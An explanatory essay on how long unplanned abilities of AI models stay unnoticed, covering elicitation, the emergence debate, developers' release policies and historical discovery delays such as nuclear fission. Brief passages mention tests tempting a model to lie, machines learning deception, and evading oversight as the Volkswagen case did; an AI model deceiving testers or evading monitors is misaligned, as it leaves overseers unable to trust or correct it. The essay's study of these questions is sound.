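# How long unplanned AI capabilities might go unnoticed after they first appear

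## What counts as unplanned, and what counts as noticed

An unplanned capability is an ability that an AI model's developer neither trained for on purpose nor predicted before training. Such abilities arise because developers train a modern model on a great many examples instead of writing in its skills one by one. They learn what the model can do by trying it out, and they discover some of its abilities late. The noticing delay is the time between when an ability is first present in a model and when someone recognises it.

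### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The model writes by repeatedly picking one of these, adding it to the text and running the function again. The function contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During pre-training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, and at every step an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares this process to autocomplete.

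A model fresh from pre-training tends to continue an instruction instead of carrying it out, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check of a proof or program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation while the model is answering.

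No one writes a rule into a model for translating Danish or spotting a bug. In an explainer, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the specifics of what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed." Researchers also can't simply read a model's skills off its finished weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and the tools meant to explain this rely on large simplifications.

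What developers can predict is the average. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's overall score at next-word prediction from small models that together used about 0.1% of the final model's resources. The forecast gave no list of tasks, which is why Bowman describes a laboratory that trains a larger model as buying a "mystery box". With GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, researchers worked out only several months after its broad release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. (Whether individual abilities arrive suddenly as models grow, or only seem to, is a separate dispute.)

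### Having an ability without showing it

A capability is something a model can do when asked in some workable way, whether or not it usually does it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a similar definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", using quotation marks to avoid crediting it with intentions. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost the skill. Models fail for similarly incidental reasons. Changing the wording of the request, or the way the software picks each word, can change the score a good deal while the weights stay the same.

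Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes a hypothetical set of a hundred tests meant to tempt a model into lying. If the model lies in none of them, the tester has learned only about those hundred situations. A model that lied in 3% of such situations would still pass all hundred tests about one time in twenty, and this assumes that the tests resemble the situations that matter.

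A latent ability is one that a model has but that ordinary prompts do not bring out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found, for example, that pretrained models were far better than people at guessing an author's gender from blog posts. Neither prompting the models with human-labelled examples nor ordinary commercial post-training brought out the full ability.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as better prompts, more computation per answer, tools, surrounding software ("scaffolding") and fine-tuning (further training). *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering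 the model brings it out, and absent if it takes explicit training. A tester following the code may therefore credit a fine-tuned model with a skill that, by this stricter definition, the fine-tuning may have taught it. The sensible test is probably how much the extra training contained. A few hundred examples that teach a model only the format of an answer reveal an ability it already had, whereas a textbook's worth of worked solutions does not.

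"Unplanned" is also hard to define precisely. A developer that trains a model to write software may get one that also finds security holes. If an engineer predicted this in a memo beforehand, the ability was planned for in the sense that it was expected, but outsiders will rarely see the memo. Calling an ability unplanned is also a weaker claim than calling it "emergent", a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses only for abilities that are hard to predict even with full information about the training. Many unplanned abilities may have been predictable if anyone had tried to predict them.

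### Can, tends to, and does reliably

Many reported surprises about AI models do not concern abilities. Some concern what researchers call propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has several options. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it doesn't produce the best rota even though it could.

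Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also distinguish tendencies from abilities mathematically. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a tendency, they multiply this by a second curve that falls as θ rises, so success is likely only when θ is within a band. For example, a model might choose between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, though both may be able to calculate the expected values correctly. In their experiments, tendencies and abilities together predicted results better than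 either did alone.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a model's chance of success on a single attempt is practically zero, high enough to count on, or in between. The middle group causes most of the confusion. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will look incapable to almost anyone who tries once, yet in 200 attempts it has about an 87% chance of at least one success. If its successor solves the same problem nine times in ten, people will report a new ability even though only the success rate changed. For many purposes the rate is what matters, but where a computer can easily check answers, a 1% success rate is already a usable ability, since the user can run 200 attempts and keep any that work. Harding and Sharadin make the related point that for some harmful outputs a single success may be enough to worry about.

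Commentators often confuse unexpected capabilities with malfunctions. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' list of unexpected capabilities includes ChatGPT answering "128" when asked to repeat the word "TheNitromeFan". This behavior was unexpected, but it belongs with the malfunctions because it is hard to see it as something the model was able to do.

### Five dates in the life of an ability

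Suppose a company finishes training a model on 2 March, and from that day the model can break the Vigenère cipher, though nobody trained it to do this or predicted that it would. The date of presence is 2 March. The Vigenère cipher is a sixteenth-century method that shifts each letter of a message by an amount taken from a repeating keyword. Breaking it without the keyword means working out the keyword's length and then solving a separate simple shift for each position in the keyword.

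On 20 May an employee has the model tidy up 4,000 scanned historical letters overnight. One letter ends with a postscript in cipher, and the output gives it in plain English. This is the first display, but nobody sees it because the file goes straight into storage. On 9 July a colleague checking the batch for spelling errors reads the postscript, assumes the model remembered it from a printed edition, and carries on. This is the first observation, the point at which a person or an automatic monitor registers the output.

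Recognition comes on 30 September. A third employee, who does puzzles at weekends, stumbles on the same letter, writes fifty new messages and enciphers each one under a random keyword. The model deciphers 46 correctly. Disclosure follows on 11 November, when the company reports the capability to a firm that still protects old customer files with this cipher.

| Interval | Days | What would have shortened it |
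|---|---|---|
| Presence to first display | 79 | Trying the model on a wide range of odd tasks |
| First display to first observation | 50 | Reading the stored outputs, by eye or by software |
| First observation to recognition | 83 | A reader who knows ciphers and has an hour for a second trial |
| Recognition to disclosure | 42 | A duty to report, and a known person to report to |

The noticing delay is 212 days, and the firm with the vulnerable files waits 254 days. If the company had read every output on the day the model produced it, and changed nothing else, it would have saved at most 50 days. A better set of tests might have cut the first interval to a week without preventing the misreading in July.

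In real cases, presence is the hardest of the five to put a date on, because by definition nobody was looking for the ability. If the developer has kept older copies of the model, someone can go back and run the new test on them. Otherwise the release date has to be used instead, and the delay counted from it is a minimum. If the ability depends on software that did not exist when the model was trained, the delay should be counted from when the model and software were first combined, because there was no workable way to test for the ability before then.

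The dates can also coincide. In a planned test of cipher-breaking, display, observation and recognition might all have happened in a single afternoon. Someone outside the developer may also be the first to recognize the capability. If a customer had understood in May what the model was doing and kept quiet, the noticing delay would have ended in May, and any further delay would have been a delay in disclosure.

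### Announcing an ability that is not there

The spelling checker's guess in July was wrong but not foolish. People also make the opposite mistake, announcing an unplanned ability when the developer had planned it, when it is trivial, or when the model does not have it.

All of these could have happened with the cipher. The training team might have included thousands of cipher puzzles without telling the people who read the outputs. The postscript might have used a single fixed shift, which is easy to undo by hand. Or the letter might really have appeared in a printed edition along with the solution, and the model might have reproduced that solution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns more generally that a task can be new to the user and still closely resemble something in the training text.

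In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a model told to output 57 whatever the question is asked for 23 + 34. Its answer is correct, but we learn nothing about its arithmetic. A test of Kevin can mislead in the same way. He might have memorised the vases along with their labels, or he might be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. A high score on many vases rules out luck but neither of these explanations, which can only be tested with vases chosen for that purpose. That is why the puzzle enthusiast's fresh messages and random keywords are better evidence than another hundred old letters would be.

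A single striking output, then, is a reason to run a trial. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed test item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", and the same caution applies to one success. A company that requires fifty fresh trials before accepting a new ability will raise few false alarms, but it will recognise real abilities later than a company that accepts the first transcript. Quick announcements should include more mistakes, so a short average delay in a record of discoveries is not necessarily a good sign.

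### What depends on the length of the delay

Forecasters who plot abilities by the date people noticed them place every point too late. If the delay is constant, the slope of the trend is still correct, but the chart understates what current models can do because it lags by the length of the delay. If the delay is growing or shrinking, the slope is also wrong.

How long a capability goes unnoticed can decide whether safety testing works. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to work out how a future system could cause harm, identify the lesser abilities that would appear first, test for those, and stop development or deployment when one appears. This assumes that the gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one is long enough for developers to notice the warning and act on it. If that takes six months, a two-year gap is ample but a four-month gap is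 too short. Testing can be slow even when the question is already known. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run a trial of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks.

For release decisions, the delay matters more when a company publishes a model's weights than when it runs the model on its own computers. A company that runs the model itself can restrict or withdraw it after a late discovery, with some disruption to customers. This is not possible once anyone can download the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users of such models can remove the safeguards more easily and work where no one is monitoring them. If abilities commonly stay unrecognised for longer than the testing period before release, the developer of an open model is making a permanent decision based on an incomplete list of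 the model's abilities.

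## Four views of how long the delay will be

Researchers and companies disagree about how long new abilities usually stay unnoticed, and hardly any give a number. Some expect users to find almost anything within days or weeks of a release. Some think abilities grow slowly enough for good measurement to predict them, so very little is ever hidden. Others think an ability can go unused for months or years because nobody asks for it in the right way. A fourth group blames institutions in which someone saw the signs or held the records but didn't examine them, believe them or tell others. A person can hold more than one of these views, and some have leaned towards different ones for different models.

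### Users will find it

One view is that the delay will last days or weeks, because users will soon try tasks that didn't occur to the developer's staff. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) reproduces a news report in which Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, describes the company's experience with GPT-3. While training the model, the staff were surprised to find that it could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people have it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), so even very odd requests should come up soon after a release.

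OpenAI has built a release policy, called iterative deployment, on this reasoning. The company releases models step by step, watches what people do with each one and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

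In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it believes AI progress is continuous. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." If AI were instead going to leap from toy problems to changing the world in a single step, present systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants.

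The same document presents OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as a product of the older way of thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, disputed this history. He argued that the GPT-2 launch was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. If that is right, a company can learn from use while being slow and careful about the first release. OpenAI also accepts a limit to its policy, saying in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

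OpenAI's newest evidence comes from a much smaller group of users. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is good evidence that use reveals things that tests miss, but most of what it revealed here concerned the model's tendencies more than its abilities. OpenAI also credits the discovery to limited, monitored use, and a public release to millions of people would be less limited and less closely monitored.

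The argument from wide use is stronger on how soon a model will display an ability than on how soon anyone will recognise or report it. OpenAI heard about the JavaScript websites because a user was pleased enough to post about them, but a user who had found a way to break into bank accounts would presumably have kept quiet.

### Good measurement will show it coming

In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng is confident that developers will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance", as long as they keep monitoring their systems and trying to make them misbehave. He expects machines to learn deception gradually, as children do. He gives the example of a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter whispered to her three-year-old brother, loudly enough for Ng to hear, to say that she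 was in the bathroom, and then hid in the closet.

Ng was answering a worry that had spread after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was a prominent example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. A model's overall error can fall smoothly while one skill jumps, which Ganguli and colleagues compare to the weather, where the average for a season is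 easier to predict than any single day.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model with N weights gets any one token right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c and α are constants and α is negative. As N grows, p climbs smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and researchers give credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly p^L. If they count wrong tokens instead, the total is roughly L(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

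Suppose five models of increasing size attempt sums with ten-digit answers, where each digit is one token. The smallest model has a 51% chance of getting each digit right, and that chance rises by 12 percentage points from each model to the next.

| Model | Average digits right, out of 10 | Whole answers right | Expected score on a 50-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
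| B | 6.3 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| C | 7.5 | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| D | 8.7 | 24.8% | 12.4 |
| E (largest) | 9.9 | 90.4% | 45.2 |

Someone who counts digits sees a straight line, and could have predicted model E's performance from the first three models. Someone who counts whole answers sees almost nothing for two models and then a steep climb. The small test makes this worse. Model B has about a 61% chance of getting none of the fifty questions right, in which case the tester would probably write it off as unable to add. (The calculation assumes that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of real models, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.)

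Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Marking whole answers produced the familiar jump on the longer answers, but the improvement was smooth when they marked the same outputs by the number of tokens they would need to add, delete or change to correct them. With more questions, even the smallest models beat chance on whole answers. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two marking rules, both all-or-nothing. They even produced a "sudden" ability in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

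Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. They agreed that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress, and they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers was already rising while their scores were still close to chance. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be correct in every token. In response, Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump and scored the probability each model gave to the right option. The jumps disappeared. They added that they were not claiming real jumps never happen.

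Later studies found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice exams during training, and still found a tipping point once overall prediction error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs with different random starting conditions. On an addition task, the runs fell into two clusters even on a continuous score, so whether a given run acquires the ability seems to depend partly on chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the index that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The index divides the total rise by the size of a typical step, so four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, even though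 most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

The dispute was still open in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet say whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In October, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the two papers as opposing positions. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who did most to explain away the jumps, co-wrote a 2025 conference paper, listed in the references of *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), titled *Why has predicting downstream capabilities of frontier AI models with scale remained elusive?* *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites this work among others when it describes forecasts for particular tasks as "substantially noisier and less reliable" than forecasts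 of overall error.

Howe (2026) has made progress, however. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe predicted when individual training runs would acquire a given ability by watching for simpler internal mechanisms that come before it. One simple warning sign gave false alarms in all ten runs that Howe had deliberately prevented from learning the ability. A stricter rule, which required a combination of mechanisms, gave no false alarms and put the runs in the correct order. But the models were small, and Howe had to know both the ability and its precursors in advance.

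A larger example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding security holes in software. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, said the company had seen the skill developing in earlier models. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that Anthropic came to expect such skills to be "sort of inherent" in its next very large model, without having to elicit them. According to Clark, even early versions of Mythos surpassed every benchmark the researchers tried. The company therefore seems to have predicted the kind of ability correctly, but it ran out of tests that could measure how strong the ability was.

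One weakness in the case for measurement is that testers can only track abilities they have already thought of. Counting correct digits would have given early warning of addition, but only to someone testing addition. Ng's side can answer that testers need only watch broad areas such as hacking or deception, and Mythos is a fair example of this approach working. Another weakness is that companies don't train a model at every size. A developer that went straight from model B to model E in the table would see scores jump from 1% to 90%, however smooth the curve between them. For many purposes the whole answer also has to be right, since a sum with one wrong digit may be out by billions.

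### Nobody has asked in the right way

On 17 July 2020, a few weeks after getting access to GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) posted a reminder to other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model produce answers. In the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine". In a longer essay, *GPT-3*, Gwern compares the problem to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to get a high score by accident, but can easily get a low one by being bored, frightened or unsure of the language.

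Gwern's essay also suggests that some abilities may emerge less suddenly than they seem to. One of Wei and colleagues' examples of a sudden jump is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and the same general type of design, later beat chance, so Wei and colleagues classed the ability as one that appears only at very large scale. Yet Gwern reports that better prompts took GPT-3 above 70%. If so, GPT-3 had at least part of the ability in 2020, and the jump marks the point at which testers' usual prompts began to work. Gwern adds that GPT-3's arithmetic improves enormously if the numbers have commas in them, so the well-known addition results probably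 also understate what those models could do.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that because a language model accepts any text on any subject, whole areas of competence may remain unknown until someone happens to supply an input that draws them out. One example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's full range of abilities. In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems, although nobody had built them for this and they had almost no relevant training data. Larger models did it better.

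GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, the example Bowman gives, went unnoticed for several months. Clark, one of Ganguli's co-authors, expected a longer delay for GPT-4. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced about a week after that model's release, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that people would discover it together "in the coming years". Clark's confidence about Mythos three years later doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic knew to look for hacking skills in 2026 and could still have missed skills it had no reason to look for.

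*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that newer models also have many undiscovered abilities, because companies put much more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one. Several commenters disagreed. One thought the gap between what models can do and what people have found had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. This commenter guessed that using vast amounts of computation on each answer might reveal what ordinary models would show 6 to 12 months later. Another asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people drew out all their abilities. That is a good test, and anyone with access to the old models could run it. The author replied that people will know much more about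 today's models in three years, even if no one can name an example now. This prediction may well be true, but it would be hard to disprove.

### Two meanings of "capability overhang"

Clark and the LessWrong author both use the word "overhang" for a model's undiscovered abilities. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used "capability overhang" differently, for the gap between what the tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, describes it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them.

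OpenAI measures this gap by how much computation people's requests use. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Among active users of ChatGPT's business version, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% the reasoning feature and 12% search. OpenAI recognised these abilities long ago and advertises them as features, so the only remaining delay is slow adoption.

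The remedies also differ. Training courses and cheaper access would help people use abilities that OpenAI already knows about, while finding unknown ones takes testing and study. An official would be wrong to read the sevenfold figure as a measure of unknown abilities. Still, the figures have some bearing on how quickly users discover abilities. If one in seven paying business users has never tried the reasoning feature, the number of people exploring a model is much smaller than the number with an account. OpenAI argues in its own favour that finding new uses for the tools takes a community of people exploring them.

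### Someone knew, or could have known

In the invented cipher case, 175 of the 254 days before disclosure came after the model had deciphered the postscript, while people overlooked the result, misread it or delayed reporting it. People who emphasize the role of institutions think real delays look much like this, and that better prompts and smoother scores would do little to shorten them. This view is more often implied than defended at length, but there is a good deal to support it.

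Companies may not look for hidden abilities, because looking takes staff away from the next product. The LessWrong post criticizes the race between developers for this reason, and the criticism would apply even if every hidden ability were easy to find. Companies may also misinterpret a result. When GPT-3 failed Word in Context, its developers had a plausible explanation based on the model's design, and a researcher who accepted it would have had little reason to spend a week trying other prompts.

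Outsiders often can't check what a model can do. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to rescore the answers of several models with claimed emergent abilities, but PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, and so were most of their outputs. They could test GPT-3 because anyone could query it, and LaMDA because its answers were available through BIG-Bench. Anyone who had the other models' outputs could have rescored them at any time.

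A company may also have a reason to keep quiet about a capability it has found. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) cites Volkswagen, which built cars to get around emissions monitors, as a reminder that evading oversight is sometimes advantageous. The paper also calls for tools that could predict a model's abilities from its weights alone, including latent ones that standard prompts do not reveal. Such tools would help with the problem Gwern describes, but they would not make a company publish what it found.

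The weakness of this view is hindsight. Once people know about an ability, they can nearly always find an old transcript that shows it among the millions in the archives, and blame whoever failed to notice. A fair accusation needs more evidence, such as signs that a competent reader at the time would have had reason to run a second trial. Some delays also had no gatekeeper. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have asked it to reason step by step, but for months the idea apparently occurred to very few people.

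### What would settle it

Much of this disagreement is factual. Past accidental discoveries in chemistry, medicine and computing can show how often the evidence was already in someone's notebook and how long it stayed there. If the evidence was rarely there, institutions are probably a smaller part of the problem than their critics think.

For AI models, it would help to have a list of who first recognised each unplanned ability and how long after release. The list would support OpenAI if users found most of the abilities in the first few weeks, and Gwern if many were found a year or more later. Developers' tests could be checked in a similar way, by comparing the abilities that companies report before release with what people discover afterwards. Ng would expect a fairly close match.

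The delay also depends on whether anyone reads the records of what models do, because an ability that appears only in unread records goes as unnoticed as one that nobody has asked for. Even people who read the records may have reasons to wait before telling anyone, such as a user with a profitable trick or a company about to launch a product.

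## Accidental discoveries and how long they took to be recognised

The evidence for several famous accidental discoveries sat in notebooks, on photographic plates or in computer files for years before anyone understood it. Natural effects such as nuclear fission existed long before anyone could observe them, so the table measures each delay from when somebody first had the material or reading that could have led to the discovery. The delay ends when somebody understood the discovery, except in the radar row, where it ends when the observer went public, and the penicillin row, where it ends when researchers cured infected animals.

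| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity of magnesium diboride | 1953 | January 2001 | About 47 years | Nobody ran the test |
| Nuclear fission | Spring 1934 | Turn of 1938–39 | About 4½ years | Experts misread the products |
| Neptune, in Galileo's notebook | Winter of 1612–13 | September 1846 | About 234 years | Galileo was charting something else |
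| Neptune, in Lalande's notebook | May 1795 | September 1846 | 51 years | A reader blamed a copying error |
| Antarctic ozone hole, in NASA's satellite data | October 1983 | December 1984 | 14 months | A processing backlog, then faulty check data |
| Pulsars, on a military radar | Summer 1967 | August 2007 | 40 years | The observer did not go public |
| Gamma-ray bursts | July 1967 | 1972 (published 1973) | About 5 years | Slow confirmation |
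| Penicillin as a medicine | September 1928 | May 1940 | 11 years 8 months | Few people tried to develop it |
| X-rays, on Goodspeed's plate | February 1890 | Early 1896 | 6 years | The photographers put the plate away |
| X-rays, in Röntgen's laboratory | 8 November 1895 | 28 December 1895 | 50 days | Röntgen's own checks |

Only the magnesium diboride discovery was delayed because nobody had tried the experiment. In every other row, somebody already had a reading or a sample that could have led to the discovery. The table probably overstates the importance of overlooked evidence, because an experiment that nobody ran leaves little for historians to find, and no list can include discoveries that nobody has made yet.

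### A chemical on the shelf

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance once it is cold enough. Magnesium diboride, a simple compound of magnesium and boron, dates from 1953, according to *Cellulose-Bound Magnesium Diboride Superconductivity* (2009). It keeps well in air, and chemists used it as a standard reagent. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* recounts that Akimitsu's group in Tokyo found only in January 2001 that it superconducts. It does so at up to 39 kelvin (−234 °C), which was a record for a simple compound of this kind.

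The basic test for superconductivity is to cool a sample and measure its resistance, and researchers had tested many compounds related to magnesium diboride. *Chemistry and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2010) describes extensive work on the diborides of transition metals, the large block of metals in the middle of the periodic table. Researchers thought magnesium diboride was uninteresting because it lacks available d-states, a type of electron state that transition metals have.

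*Superconductivity of magnesium diboride* (2015) similarly conjectures that nobody ran the proper test because the material did not look the way people expected a high-temperature superconductor to look. *What Tc can teach about superconductivity* suggests a more practical reason, which is that magnesium and boron melt at such different temperatures that the compound is hard to make. That might have discouraged someone who had to make it from scratch, but it does little to explain why nobody tested the samples other chemists already had.

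Magnesium diboride is an almost perfect example of the standard theory of superconductivity, which physicists had had since 1957, so nobody had to wait for a new theory. A rule of thumb about where to look had kept physicists away from it. Once the Tokyo group had announced its result, physicists packed a session on the compound at a meeting in Seattle on 12 March 2001. *Review of superconducting properties of MgB2* (2001) counts more than 260 studies by the end of July. Some researchers went back to other neglected materials and found that a compound of calcium and graphite superconducts at 11.5 kelvin.

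### Splitting uranium without knowing it

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Uranium has 92 and barium has 56. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at one element after another. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) explains that the nucleus usually absorbed the neutron, and then one of its neutrons turned into a proton, which moved the atom up one place in the periodic table. Uranium was the heaviest known element, so Fermi hoped to make element 93 from it.

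The uranium did become radioactive, but in a more complicated way than Fermi expected. Physicists tell radioactive substances apart by their half-life, the time it takes half of the atoms to decay. Fermi expected one or two half-lives and found more than four. He concentrated on a substance with a half-life of 13 minutes.

The group had far too little of this substance to weigh, so they had to see which ordinary element it followed through a chemical reaction. In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, Fermi described dissolving the irradiated uranium in nitric acid, adding a manganese salt, and turning the manganese into solid manganese dioxide. A large share of the radioactivity left the solution with the solid. This was the behaviour expected of element 93, because the periodic tables of the time put it below rhenium, in the same column as manganese. Fermi also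 ruled out the elements from 86 to 92. He saw no need to go lower, because nobody believed that a neutron could knock anything bigger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus.

Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover rhenium, objected that same year. According to the German Chemical Society (GDCh), she showed by experiment that a series of medium-weight elements also come out of solution with manganese dioxide under Fermi's conditions. The test therefore could not distinguish element 93 from them. Noddack also proposed an alternative, which *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) translates as "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments".

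Noddack was right on both points. Pearson notes that the radioactivity Fermi had attributed to new heavy elements came from technetium, element 43, a fragment of split uranium. Technetium sits between manganese and rhenium in the same column of the periodic table, so it followed the manganese in Fermi's chemical separations, and he placed the unknown element in the right column but the wrong row.

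Fermi knew of Noddack's paper and did nothing about it. His colleague Emilio Segrè later suggested a personal reason. Noddack and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43 (technetium), and physicists suspected them of announcing results too early. Noddack does not seem to have pressed her idea either. According to *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission*, nobody took it seriously, "not even the author herself".

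Physicists also had a strong theoretical reason to reject the idea that uranium could split. George Gamow's theory, published in 1928, held that a fragment leaving the nucleus has to get through an electrical barrier, and that its chance of doing so falls exponentially as the product of the two fragments' charges rises. That product is 180 if uranium gives off an alpha particle (charges of 2 and 90) and 2,116 if it splits into equal halves (46 and 46). Pearson reports that, for slow neutrons, the theory made an even split 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the loss of an alpha particle.

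The arithmetic was correct, but it relied on a poor model of the collision, in which the neutron knocks out one small cluster of particles and leaves the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. Niels Bohr argued in 1936 that the neutron instead shares its energy with the whole nucleus. The nucleus can then wobble, stretch and pinch in two like a drop of liquid, and the repulsion between its 92 protons helps push the halves apart.

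In Berlin, Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann repeated and extended Fermi's experiments. Strassmann reported finding barium in irradiated uranium as early as 1936. In a reply to a letter in Physics Today's *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (2015), Pearson quotes Meitner as responding, "Leave that to us physicists, and throw your results in the garbage can." Strassmann was a trusted colleague who, unlike Noddack, had not wrongly claimed to have discovered an element, so Noddack's reputation probably mattered less than the physics did.

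Pearson was answering a letter from Ruth Lewin Sime, Meitner's biographer, who argues that chemists deserve some of the blame. They had assumed that elements beyond uranium would behave like transition metals, and as long as leading chemists were sure they had found such elements, physicists had little reason to rethink the nucleus. The same assumption later led Segrè to make the opposite mistake. *Maria Goeppert Mayer's Theoretical Work on Rare-Earth and Transuranic Elements* (2008) describes how he had the real element 93 in the laboratory, took it for a fission fragment because it did not resemble rhenium, and published a paper on an "unsuccessful search".

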